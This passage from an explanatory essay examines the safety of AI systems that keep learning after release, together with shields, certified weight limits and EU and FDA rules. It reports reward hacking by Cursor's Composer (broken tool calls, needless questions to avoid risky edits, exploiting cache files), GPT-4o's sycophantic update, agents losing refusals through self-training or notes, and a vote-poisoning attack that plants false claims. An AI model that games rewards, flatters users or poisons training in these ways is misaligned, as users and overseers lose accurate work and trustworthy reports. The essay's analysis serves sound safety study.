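The formula is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but not for people with irregular work. There were many reasons to expect such people among benefit recipients. According to Austaxpolicy, lawmakers had amended social security legislation more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs.

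The specification was wrong, but a check for gaps and conflicts would have found nothing, since the formula produced one answer for every pair of figures. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme was inaccurate and broke the law on how to calculate income. Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

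The pilot began in April 2015, and the government stopped using averaging as the only basis for debts in November 2019. In 2020, it reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports a total of $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, while Information Age reports that 526,000 people received notices. Repeatability made the harm worse because the program applied the same mistake to each of them.

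Anyone with access to the program could trace a debt to a single division, but it was much harder to find out how that division had become government policy. The Royal Commission held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses, and the government produced more than 958,000 documents, but the Commission had so little direct evidence that it relied heavily on old emails and briefings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) is a further investigation into six people whom the Royal Commission had referred. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission also warned that more sophisticated AI could make it harder to understand where a failure arose.

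Evidence that the formula was wrong existed while the scheme was running. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* cites many tribunal decisions that rejected the method. The scheme continued anyway, so it failed partly because officials did not act on outcomes they already had.

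A learning system might have used the tribunal decisions, but these covered only people who contested their debts. Repayments would have been a worse guide, because some people took out loans or used credit cards to repay what the scheme claimed. A system that counted each repayment as a confirmed debt would have rated the formula as more reliable. A system rewarded for the money recovered would have learned to send more notices.

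A learning system could have found the error reliably only with the actual fortnightly pay of a random sample of recipients, including those who paid without complaint. With the same records, a clerk could have found the error without a learning system by comparing each person's actual income with the average.

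## Safety of systems that keep learning: how updates go wrong

A test result applies to the version that somebody tested, and a system that keeps learning produces a new version with every update:

θ_new = U(θ_old, experience),

where θ stands for the weights and U for the learning procedure. The test covered θ_old. Most updates are small, so the new version probably behaves like the old one in most situations, but the old test can't show where the two differ.

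Cursor can release a new version of Composer, its coding agent, every five hours. If outside testers took two weeks to examine one version, Cursor could release about 67 more in that time. Cursor runs its own tests before each release, but they find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. If one update in a thousand introduced a serious fault that the tests missed, then with four updates a day, the chance of at least one such fault in a year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁶⁰, or about 77%.

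Goemans and colleagues warn that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour because hostile users feed it bad data, or because later training accidentally removes its safety training. Gabe Goodhart, the IBM architect who defended static weights, says that a model that keeps learning could start to behave differently for different users. Testers would then have many versions to examine at once.

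### Composer's broken commands and needless questions

Cursor's model Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's training software originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a valid attempt at a hard task earns 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and succeeds 20% of the time. Its average reward is −0.6. If q is the probability that Composer makes a valid attempt, the average push on q has the same form as in the Tab example:

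q × (1 − q) × (reward for a valid attempt − reward for a broken call).

A discarded call has the same effect as a reward of 0, so the last factor is −0.6 and valid attempts become rarer. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, the last factor becomes −0.6 + 1 = 0.4, and valid attempts become more common again. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found this fault.

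Cursor found another problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a bad edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too many questions, so Composer learned to use them to put off risky edits. Its editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't changed the reward.

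Some measures of quality improve when Composer asks questions instead of making hard edits. Suppose users make 60 easy requests, for which 90% of Composer's edits stay in the code, and 40 hard ones, for which 40% stay. If Composer attempts every request, 70 of 100 edits survive. If it asks a question in every hard case instead, 54 of 60 edits survive, so the survival rate rises to 90% while users get 16 fewer useful edits. Cursor used edit survival as one of its measures to show that Composer had improved, but the rate is informative only alongside the number of edits.

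Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live use but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done, so every hack serves as a bug report. This is plausible when the model issues a broken command, but less so when it asks a needless question, which a user may take for diligence. Cursor caught that second hack by watching a graph.

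Hacking also occurs in training before release. Cursor had Composer 2.5 practise by rebuilding features that had been deleted from real programs. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor's monitoring tools found both. Engineers can study hacks in simulated training without affecting customers, but hacks that arise in live training develop in customers' own projects.

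### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had retrained the model and people had approved the release, so the model did not change itself in use. But the update used feedback from users, and any system that learns from such feedback could go wrong the same way.

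OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can change the model's behaviour. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on votes, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on votes | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
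|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

If the weight starts at 0.3, a change that adds 0.1 leaves the frank answer ahead. Two such changes put the flattering answer ahead, although an engineer who tested each one separately would have approved both. In its early assessment, OpenAI described a similar problem with the update, which also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

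OpenAI's reviews missed the problem. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up votes that had helped to train the model, so flattery was likely to score well there too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

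OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI could repair the model quickly because it still had an unchanged earlier version to restore.

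### Users who mean harm

Honest users pushed GPT-4o towards flattery without meaning to. Hostile users can choose what they want a model to learn.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known early case. Microsoft launched Tay on a Wednesday in March 2016, and by Friday its head of research was apologising for the bot's offensive tweets (Vanian, 2016). According to The Next Web (2016), Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay with a small group of users. The company blamed a "coordinated attack" on a specific vulnerability but didn't describe the vulnerability. People often cite Tay as a warning about machines that learn from the public, but we can't tell from Microsoft's explanation whether the attackers changed Tay's weights, changed its stored data or only found messages that produced bad replies.

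*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack that works through learning. The attacker needs only an ordinary account on a service that trains its language model on users' votes. She might ask the model to choose at random between a true statement, that a certain bank is sound, and a false one, that it has failed. She votes for the false statement whenever it appears and against the true one. When the company next trains on users' votes, the model becomes more likely to make the false claim, including in answers to other people.

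Hillel and colleagues used votes to plant invented facts and false financial news in a model, and to make it write less secure code. Each vote is a normal use of the service, so there is no break-in to detect. The attack is probably easiest on obscure subjects, where there are few honest votes to outweigh the attacker's. To do the same to XCON, an attacker would have had to persuade a knowledge engineer to type in a false rule.

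### Losing what the system knew

Training a neural network on new data can destroy its earlier abilities, even when the data is good. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because old and new tasks share weights.

Suppose a clinic's model predicts the length of a visit by adding *a* minutes for a blood test and *b* minutes for an X-ray. In winter, every patient has both and the visit takes 20 minutes. Training starts both weights at zero and raises them equally, to *a* = 10 and *b* = 10. In spring, every patient has only a blood test, which takes 4 minutes. Training on the spring visits lowers *a* to 4 and leaves *b* at 10, because no spring patient has an X-ray. When patients who need both return the next winter, the model predicts 14 minutes instead of 20.

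A single pair of weights, a = 4 and b = 16, would have been right in both seasons. Training on spring visits alone can't find it, but training on a mixture of winter and spring visits, called replay, can. The IBM article describes two other remedies. Regularisation limits changes to weights that matter for old tasks, and dynamic architectures add new capacity for new skills. In the clinic, regularisation would keep the weight a near 10, which protects the winter predictions but leaves the spring ones too high.

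Further training can change the weights behind a safety behaviour, just as it can change any others. For example, if a model has learned to refuse requests for malicious code and its new training data contain no such requests, the data will not correct an update that weakens the refusals.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at tasks it has already learned. Loss of plasticity matters for safety because a system that can no longer learn can't be corrected by further training.

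In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on a long series of equally hard tasks. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

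They found the same decline in a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, a standard learning method did worse after each change. Even with constant friction, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode.

Most units in the ant's network had become dormant. In a common design, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the total becomes negative for every input, the unit's output and gradient are always 0, so training can't reactivate it. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to fresh random values at each step. This method, combined with a slight penalty on large weights, kept the ant learning.

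Researchers have since disagreed about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) point out that the usual experiments switch tasks abruptly, whereas many real changes are gradual. The word "sick", for example, came to mean "cool" while people still used it to mean "ill". When Liu and Mou blended each task into the next, networks kept their ability to learn for much longer. They conclude that standard benchmarks may exaggerate the problem.

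Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned and threw the copy away. Every model eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese, and larger ones generally held out longer. The decline began after about

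T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

language blocks, where P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by only about 77%. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt change can't be the only cause. It may still speed up the decline. The 27-million-weight model fell below its starting level after 320 billion tokens with abrupt switches and after 475 billion with the mixture. Dormant units, growing weights and changes in the models' attention did not consistently match the decline, so its cause remains unclear. The decline was also small, and differences between the training languages were often large enough to hide it. Today's largest models are far bigger than any in the study, and the formula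 may not hold for them.

### Safety training that wears off

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's safety changes as it continues to train on material it generates. In one method they studied, Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and solves them. They ran this for 200 steps and gave the model a standard set of harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe answers drifted downwards throughout, although the coding problems contained nothing explicitly harmful.

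Some of these models were base models, which haven't had the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, so their decline is weak evidence that safety training wears off. The results for two agents are better evidence. One, built on an instruction-trained version of Llama, scored lower on a test of agent safety after learning from planning tasks it had generated. The other, which operates a computer, refused harmful instructions before its self-training and carried them out afterwards. It also stopped avoiding phishing websites.

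Restoring safety afterwards was harder than losing it. Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute-Zero model a short course of safety training, which raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before the decline.

### Harmless notes, harmful actions

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay frozen. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent write notes on strategies from ordinary programming tasks and use them later. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% before it had any notes to 54.4% with them.

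Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same pattern with seven language models that did web and household tasks. The agents collected notes only from harmless tasks and were then given harmful requests. To check whether longer prompts caused the pattern, the researchers also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser requests that succeeded.

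| Model | Without notes | With notes from harmless tasks | With extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The harm therefore came from the content of the notes. Zhao and colleagues explain that notes from successful work describe how to do things and almost never when to refuse. For example, a routine for lighting a stove to cook dinner can also be used to burn a house down. Agents became even less safe when they retrieved more notes at once. In a minority of cases, the notes mainly taught the agent to format its commands correctly, so it had been safe before only because it got the format wrong.

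The bank agent described earlier wrote notes of exactly this kind, and the researchers did not test whether they made it easier to misuse.

Storing refusals along with successes made Zhao and colleagues' agents safer, but it also made them refuse harmless requests. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still well below the original 99.4%.

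A single episode can change how an agent behaves. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a customer-service agent dealt with 100 simulated customers and answered ten test questions after every tenth one. Its answers stayed about equally safe until the 60th customer, then became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and come to associate refunds with good ratings. Testing that stopped after the 50th customer would have missed this change. However, ten questions are a coarse measure, and real customers may rate differently from simulated ones.

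Even rearranging an agent's steps can reduce safety. Shao and colleagues used a program that searches for better ways to organise coding work. The program settled on having the agent write three solutions and combine them into one answer. The combining step favoured detailed solutions, and the most detailed solution to a harmful request is often the most dangerous. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

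### Is a fixed policy safer?

Behdin and colleagues want deployed agents to keep learning, but they present the argument against it before rejecting it. Engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release, catalogue its failures and measure the limits of its performance. If an agent keeps learning, the catalogue of its failures goes out of date, as the refund agent's would have done somewhere between the 50th and 60th customers.

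By this argument, tests of a fixed policy remain valid descriptions of its behaviour, but that behaviour may not remain safe. The amiodarone alert stopped working for new patients even though its rule hadn't changed. Thorough testing is also much easier for some systems than for others. A tester can check all eight kinds of patient in the thyroid table, but not every request that a frozen language model might receive.

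Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks. The hospital's alerts support both points. The amiodarone rule degraded because nobody intervened, and an edit caused the lead-test rule to fail. CrowdStrike's crash also followed an update that people had written.

Their reply shows that freezing a policy does not remove risk, but it doesn't show that learning reduces it. The learning systems also needed human intervention, since Cursor's engineers had to repair Composer's reward twice. The large literature on safe reinforcement learning, which Behdin and colleagues cite as a sign that safety requires adaptation, would be just as large if adaptation were dangerous and researchers were trying to contain it. Work on training agents to act cautiously in unfamiliar situations doesn't show that safety requires adaptation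 either, because engineers can freeze a cautious agent after training.

Behdin and colleagues limit their thesis to systems with a reward that people can trust, so they could object that many of these failures fall outside it. That objection is fair for poisoned votes, but it is hard to know in advance whether a reward can be trusted. OpenAI had good reason to think that users' votes were useful until the model began to flatter people.

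A continual learner is safer than a fixed policy if its bad updates cause fewer harmful mistakes than its other updates prevent. As a rough calculation, suppose a fixed policy makes no harmful mistakes on the day it is released, one the next day, two the day after and so on, until engineers retrain it every 30 days. That comes to 435 harmful mistakes a month, or 5,220 in twelve months. A continual learner avoids all of these but has one bad update a year, which causes H harmful mistakes before somebody reverses it. The learner is safer if H is below 5,220. H might be 50 for a machine in one factory, but it could be in the millions for a chatbot with 500 million weekly users.

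Nobody in this dispute has measured both sides of that comparison. Shao's and Zhao's teams compared agents before and after learning, but the world around the agents stayed the same, so learning had no drift to correct and little chance to make them safer. Behdin and colleagues' rusting pendulum did change, but they measured only reward. The results from Cursor Tab and Lyft also concern performance. The accounts of real failures, from the hospital alerts to GPT-4o, don't include the number of comparable systems that ran without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate for either kind of system.

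A useful trial would run three versions of one system on the same changing task for many months. One would stay frozen, one would get a tested replacement every month, and one would learn continually. The researchers would count harmful actions, how long each fault lasted before someone noticed it, and any new faults the repairs introduced. They would also need to count the harmless requests each version refused, because otherwise a system that refuses everything would appear safest.

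## Controlling change: tests, constraints and law

A company that updates a deployed system can test each new version before releasing it, block dangerous actions in every version, or limit how much an update can change the model's weights. Regulators in Europe and the United States let companies declare some changes in advance so that each one doesn't need a new approval.

### A gate before each release

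A release gate is a series of checks that a new version must pass before it replaces the current one. The team first runs the new version on stored cases. If it passes, the team releases it to a small share of users and compares their results with everyone else's. The team then widens the release in steps, keeping the current version ready to restore.

For a system that learns in use, the gate should test the learning procedure as well as the weights, because the weights will soon change. Behdin and colleagues suggest changing the test environment, for example by perturbing the rewards or skewing what the agent observes, to see how the learner reacts. They also recommend a fallback policy that engineers can switch on if the learner misbehaves. But they advise treating saved models as "evolving rather than versioned", which makes it harder to keep a fallback, because a team can restore only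 a version it has kept.

A small trial can miss a rare fault. If each request has a probability p of a harmful answer, the chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 requests without a harmful answer, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service with 400 million requests a day, like Cursor Tab, would give about 400,000 harmful answers daily.

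Many small updates can each pass the gate and still add up to a large loss. Suppose the gate accepts any candidate that scores at most 1 point below the current version. If the first version scores 95% and each update loses 0.9 points, every update passes, but the score falls to 77% after 20 of them. At four releases a day, this takes five days. The remedy is to also compare each candidate with a fixed reference version, although someone has to replace the reference when the right answers change.

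Reusing the same stored cases for every update also weakens the gate, because developers gradually tune their models to those cases. The gate therefore needs a supply of new cases.

Restoring an old version does not undo what the new one did, such as sending wrong invoices. If an agent has written itself a note that refunds earn good ratings, the team has to restore the old notes as well as the old weights.

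### A shield around the learner

A shield checks each action just before the agent carries it out. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues set out the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). People write a safety rule in formal logic and build a simplified model of how the world responds to the agent. A program uses both to work out which actions in each situation leave the agent able to keep obeying the rule. The shield either offers the agent only those actions or lets it choose freely and replaces any dangerous choice.

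Suppose a factory cart learns to deliver boards quickly along a track that ends at a drop. Each second, it can speed up by 1 metre per second, hold its speed or slow down by 2 metres per second. It then travels at the new speed for one second. The rule is that it must never go over the edge. The cart is now 8 metres from the edge and moving at 4 metres per second.

| Action | Metres this second | Metres while braking to a stop | Total | Shield |
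|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 5 | 5 | 3 + 1 | 9 | Blocks it |
| Hold at 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | Allows it |
| Brake to 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Allows it |

Speeding up would not break the rule immediately, because the cart would still have 3 metres left. But even with the brakes fully on, it would go over the edge two seconds later, so the shield has to block the action now.

This protection does not depend on the agent's weights. If a bad update makes the cart try to speed up at every step, the shield still stops the cart before the edge, so engineers can let it keep learning without testing every new policy for this one danger.

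The protection depends on an accurate model of the brakes. If they wear until they reduce the speed by only 1 metre per second each second, a cart that holds its speed at 4 will now travel 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres before stopping. The shield still calculates 6 and allows it, so the cart goes over the edge. The safety rule was still correct, but as with the amiodarone alert, the program's description of the world was out of date.

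Someone therefore has to measure the brakes and recompute the shield. Engineers could design the shield for worn brakes from the start, but the cart would then be slower than necessary whenever the brakes were good. The cart might also learn from experience to brake earlier, but it might have to go over the edge to learn this.

Later researchers have relaxed the need for an exact model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses a probabilistic model and blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. This suits settings where every action carries some risk, but people still have to supply the probabilities. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga and colleagues, 2022) builds an approximate model from the agent's experience and updates the shield as the agent gains more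 experience. This reduces upkeep, but the shield can't reliably block dangers the agent hasn't yet encountered.

A shield also needs a definition of the unsafe action. A sensor can measure whether a position on a track is "over the edge", but OpenAI had no comparable formula for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update. A list of forbidden commands would not have stopped Composer from asking needless questions.

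### A box for the weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, restrict the weights that an update can produce. Their method finds a region around the current weights in which every setting meets a requirement, such as 90% accuracy on an existing task. Later training can change the weights freely within that region, and if an update would take them outside it, the method moves them back in.

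In their notation, a connected region T that contains the current weights is safe if, for every setting θ′ in T,

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ.

Here φ measures the model's error on input x with correct answer y, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. E is the average over the cases of the existing task, and δ is the highest error rate allowed. In the experiments, T is a box, with a lower and upper limit for each weight.

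The model of clinic visits from the previous section has two weights, *a* for a blood test and *b* for an X-ray. After the winter, when every patient has both tests, each weight is 10. Suppose winter predictions must stay within 3 minutes of 20, so *a* + *b* must be between 17 and 23. A box that lets each weight range from 8.5 to 11.5 meets this requirement, because the weights add up to 17 at its lowest corner and 23 at its highest.

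Training on the spring visits, which involve only a 4-minute blood test, would lower *a* to 4, but the program stops it at 8.5. The winter prediction is then 18.5 minutes, instead of the 14 that unrestricted training would have produced. But the spring prediction is 8.5 minutes, more than twice the correct 4.

A box with *a* from 7 to 10 and *b* from 10 to 13 is the same size and just as safe, and it lets *a* fall to 7. To choose this box, an engineer has to know what sort of patients to expect. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore let the program use a small sample of expected future data, which they call a lookahead buffer.

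No certified box that contains the current setting can also contain the best one, *a* = 4 and *b* = 16, which predicts winter visits perfectly. Any box containing both would also contain *a* = 4 and *b* = 10, which predicts 14 minutes for a winter visit. So the method can rule out a good update because a bad one lies in the same box.

The program passes ranges through the network, because a box for a network with n weights has 2ⁿ corners, too many to check one by one. If a weight lies between 2 and 3 and its input is 4, their product lies between 8 and 12, and the next layer receives that range. The program then compares the lowest possible final score for the right answer with the highest possible scores for the wrong ones. If the right answer's score is still higher, the network gets that case right at every setting in the box. The program enlarges the box while trying to keep the worst-case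 accuracy high enough, then checks the final box separately.

### What the certificate covers, and its price

The guarantee holds for any data or training method, as long as the program keeps the weights in the box. Even an attacker who controlled all the new training data could not push the old task's accuracy below the limit. The usual defences against forgetting, such as replay, offer no such guarantee.

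The guarantee covers only the property that people specified, averaged over cases like those in the test sample. A model could meet it and still fail badly for a small group of patients. The sample also needs a safety margin. With N test cases and 95% confidence, the worst-case error rate on the sample must be below δ by at least

√(ln 20 ÷ 2N).

With 1,000 cases, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so certifying 90% accuracy requires at least 93.9% on the sample for every setting in the box.

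The certificate also preserves old answers after they become wrong. If the clinic bought a faster X-ray machine and winter visits fell to 12 minutes, the box would still force the model to predict at least 17. The clinic would have to drop the certificate and compute a new one from new data. Even when the old answers stay right, each additional task to preserve adds another region, and the weights have to stay where all the regions overlap.

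Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues timed their method on two small tasks of recognising handwritten digits. Ordinary training took about 16 seconds and their method took about 43, including 13 to find the region. The bigger drawback was that the method limited further learning. Once the first pair of digits had been certified, the model got only 20% of the second pair right when the program had no information about what came next. With a lookahead buffer and 82.5% of the weights frozen, the average rose to 73%, although results varied widely between runs.

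The researchers tested small models or updated only a small part of a model. In the language experiments, for example, they left the language models unchanged and updated a single layer that sorted the models' output into hate speech and other text. The ranges become looser as networks get deeper, so the early layers of a deep network may be unable to change much. The results are good evidence that researchers can certify updates to small classifiers, but they do not show that anyone can yet do so for a whole large language model.

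### The same file, a different model

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, rather than the computing time. The model's benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals apply to one exact file. Training produces a different file, so the company has to repeat that work.

This is a sound argument about what a test result refers to, but no experiment could show that every changed weight makes a model unsafe. Regulators also distinguish changes that need a new assessment from those that don't, as described below.

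Their method uses rounding to preserve the original file. Companies often store each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 levels. If three neighbouring levels are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a weight stored as 0.2 can move anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25 and still round to 0.2. The method trains weights only within these ranges and saves the changes separately. Rounding the updated weights gives back the released file, and removing the changes restores the original model.

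On published models, the method added 83–99% of a set of facts. It nearly always returned the original file exactly, although in two long runs one weight out of 1.4 billion left its gap.

However, an unchanged file is weak evidence of unchanged behaviour. After one model had learned the first of six tasks, its score on HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings for short texts, was 8.2 points lower. In another experiment, training had damaged the model so badly that it could no longer predict text, and it remained useless even after the researchers moved every weight back into its gap. The gaps come from how the company rounded the weights, and nobody chose them to protect any behaviour.

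Liu and colleagues accept this and do not claim that the release's validation carries over to the updated model, which still needs its own tests. Their method can restore a tested version exactly and limits how far each weight can move.

### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Recital 12, part of the Act's introduction, describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. A system doesn't have to be adaptive to meet the definition, and the capacity to infer distinguishes AI from other software.

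Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Some symbolic systems still count as AI, because the same recital counts reasoning from encoded knowledge as inference. The Commission's non-binding guidelines treat early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but exclude a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a fixed formula.

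The boundary is hard to apply because people wrote the rules for both XCON and Robodebt. XCON would probably count as AI because it reasoned from encoded knowledge through a thousand steps. A formula like Robodebt's probably would not, because it only carried out a calculation that people had specified. The definition is therefore a poor guide to danger. Robodebt's division by 26 harmed hundreds of thousands of people, and a European version might fall outside the Act, though other laws would still apply.

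### Feedback loops and planned changes

Most of the Act's detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's credit. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

Suppose a bank's credit model learns from repayments, which it sees only for people whose loans it approved. If it wrongly rejects young applicants, it receives no evidence that they would have repaid, so the mistake can last indefinitely. The bank could get that evidence by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. This is exploration, like the coding assistant's occasional trial suggestions, but some of the loans would go unpaid.

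Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The bank might state that it will update the weights every month from repayments and keep accuracy above a certain level. An update within those limits would not need a new assessment, but using the model to screen job applicants would need one because that is a new purpose.

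*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider has to give about future changes. "The weights will change as the model learns" covers every possible update, so granting an exception on that basis would make the assessment pointless. The provider can't list the exact future weights, because the data don't exist yet. If the model is small enough to have a certified region, the provider could specify that region instead, which would be precise without requiring exact weights.

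Article 43 applies when a system changes, so an unchanged rule that goes out of date, like the one behind the amiodarone alert, would not trigger it. The Act addresses such failures through a separate duty to monitor high-risk systems in use.

EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains a technical correction to Article 43(3), which covers products already subject to other EU safety laws. It also explains that products meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements count as meeting the corresponding part of Article 15. Neither explanation concerns feedback loops or planned changes.

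An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and by 12 months for the products in Annex I, such as medical devices. The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products, so there is no enforcement record yet to show how regulators will interpret the exception.

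### The FDA's change control plans

US medical device law also developed around products that stay the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a further submission when the manufacturer changes it. In 2019, the agency proposed the predetermined change control plan, which would let it approve some changes in advance. It issued final recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and another final version in August 2025.

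A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on scans from new machines.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* notes that it must include acceptance criteria set in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

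Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the August guidance, explain that the manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new marketing application for each. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or new uses. The manufacturer can release a change only if it passes checks the FDA has approved beforehand.

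An example of how a plan works is Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The first version, which the FDA authorised in 2024, uses only CT scans. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When those data are missing, the program uses the first version instead.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

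| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the program identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients whom it correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The plan required evidence that the new version was not worse by 10 percentage points or more. For patients with the disease, the new version improved by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1), so it passed easily. But the margin is generous. If the results had been reversed, with three fewer patients identified, the interval would have been −9.1 to +1.2 and the update would still have passed this comparison. The plan also required each update to meet the original device's targets for overall accuracy, which limits how far small losses could accumulate over successive updates.

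The cases came from records collected between 2005 and 2018, so the comparison doesn't show how well either version works after more recent changes in scanners or patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve. The update was a single planned release, and the device did not learn while in use. The example therefore shows that a plan can cover a well-defined upgrade, but it doesn't set a precedent for a device that changes itself between patients.

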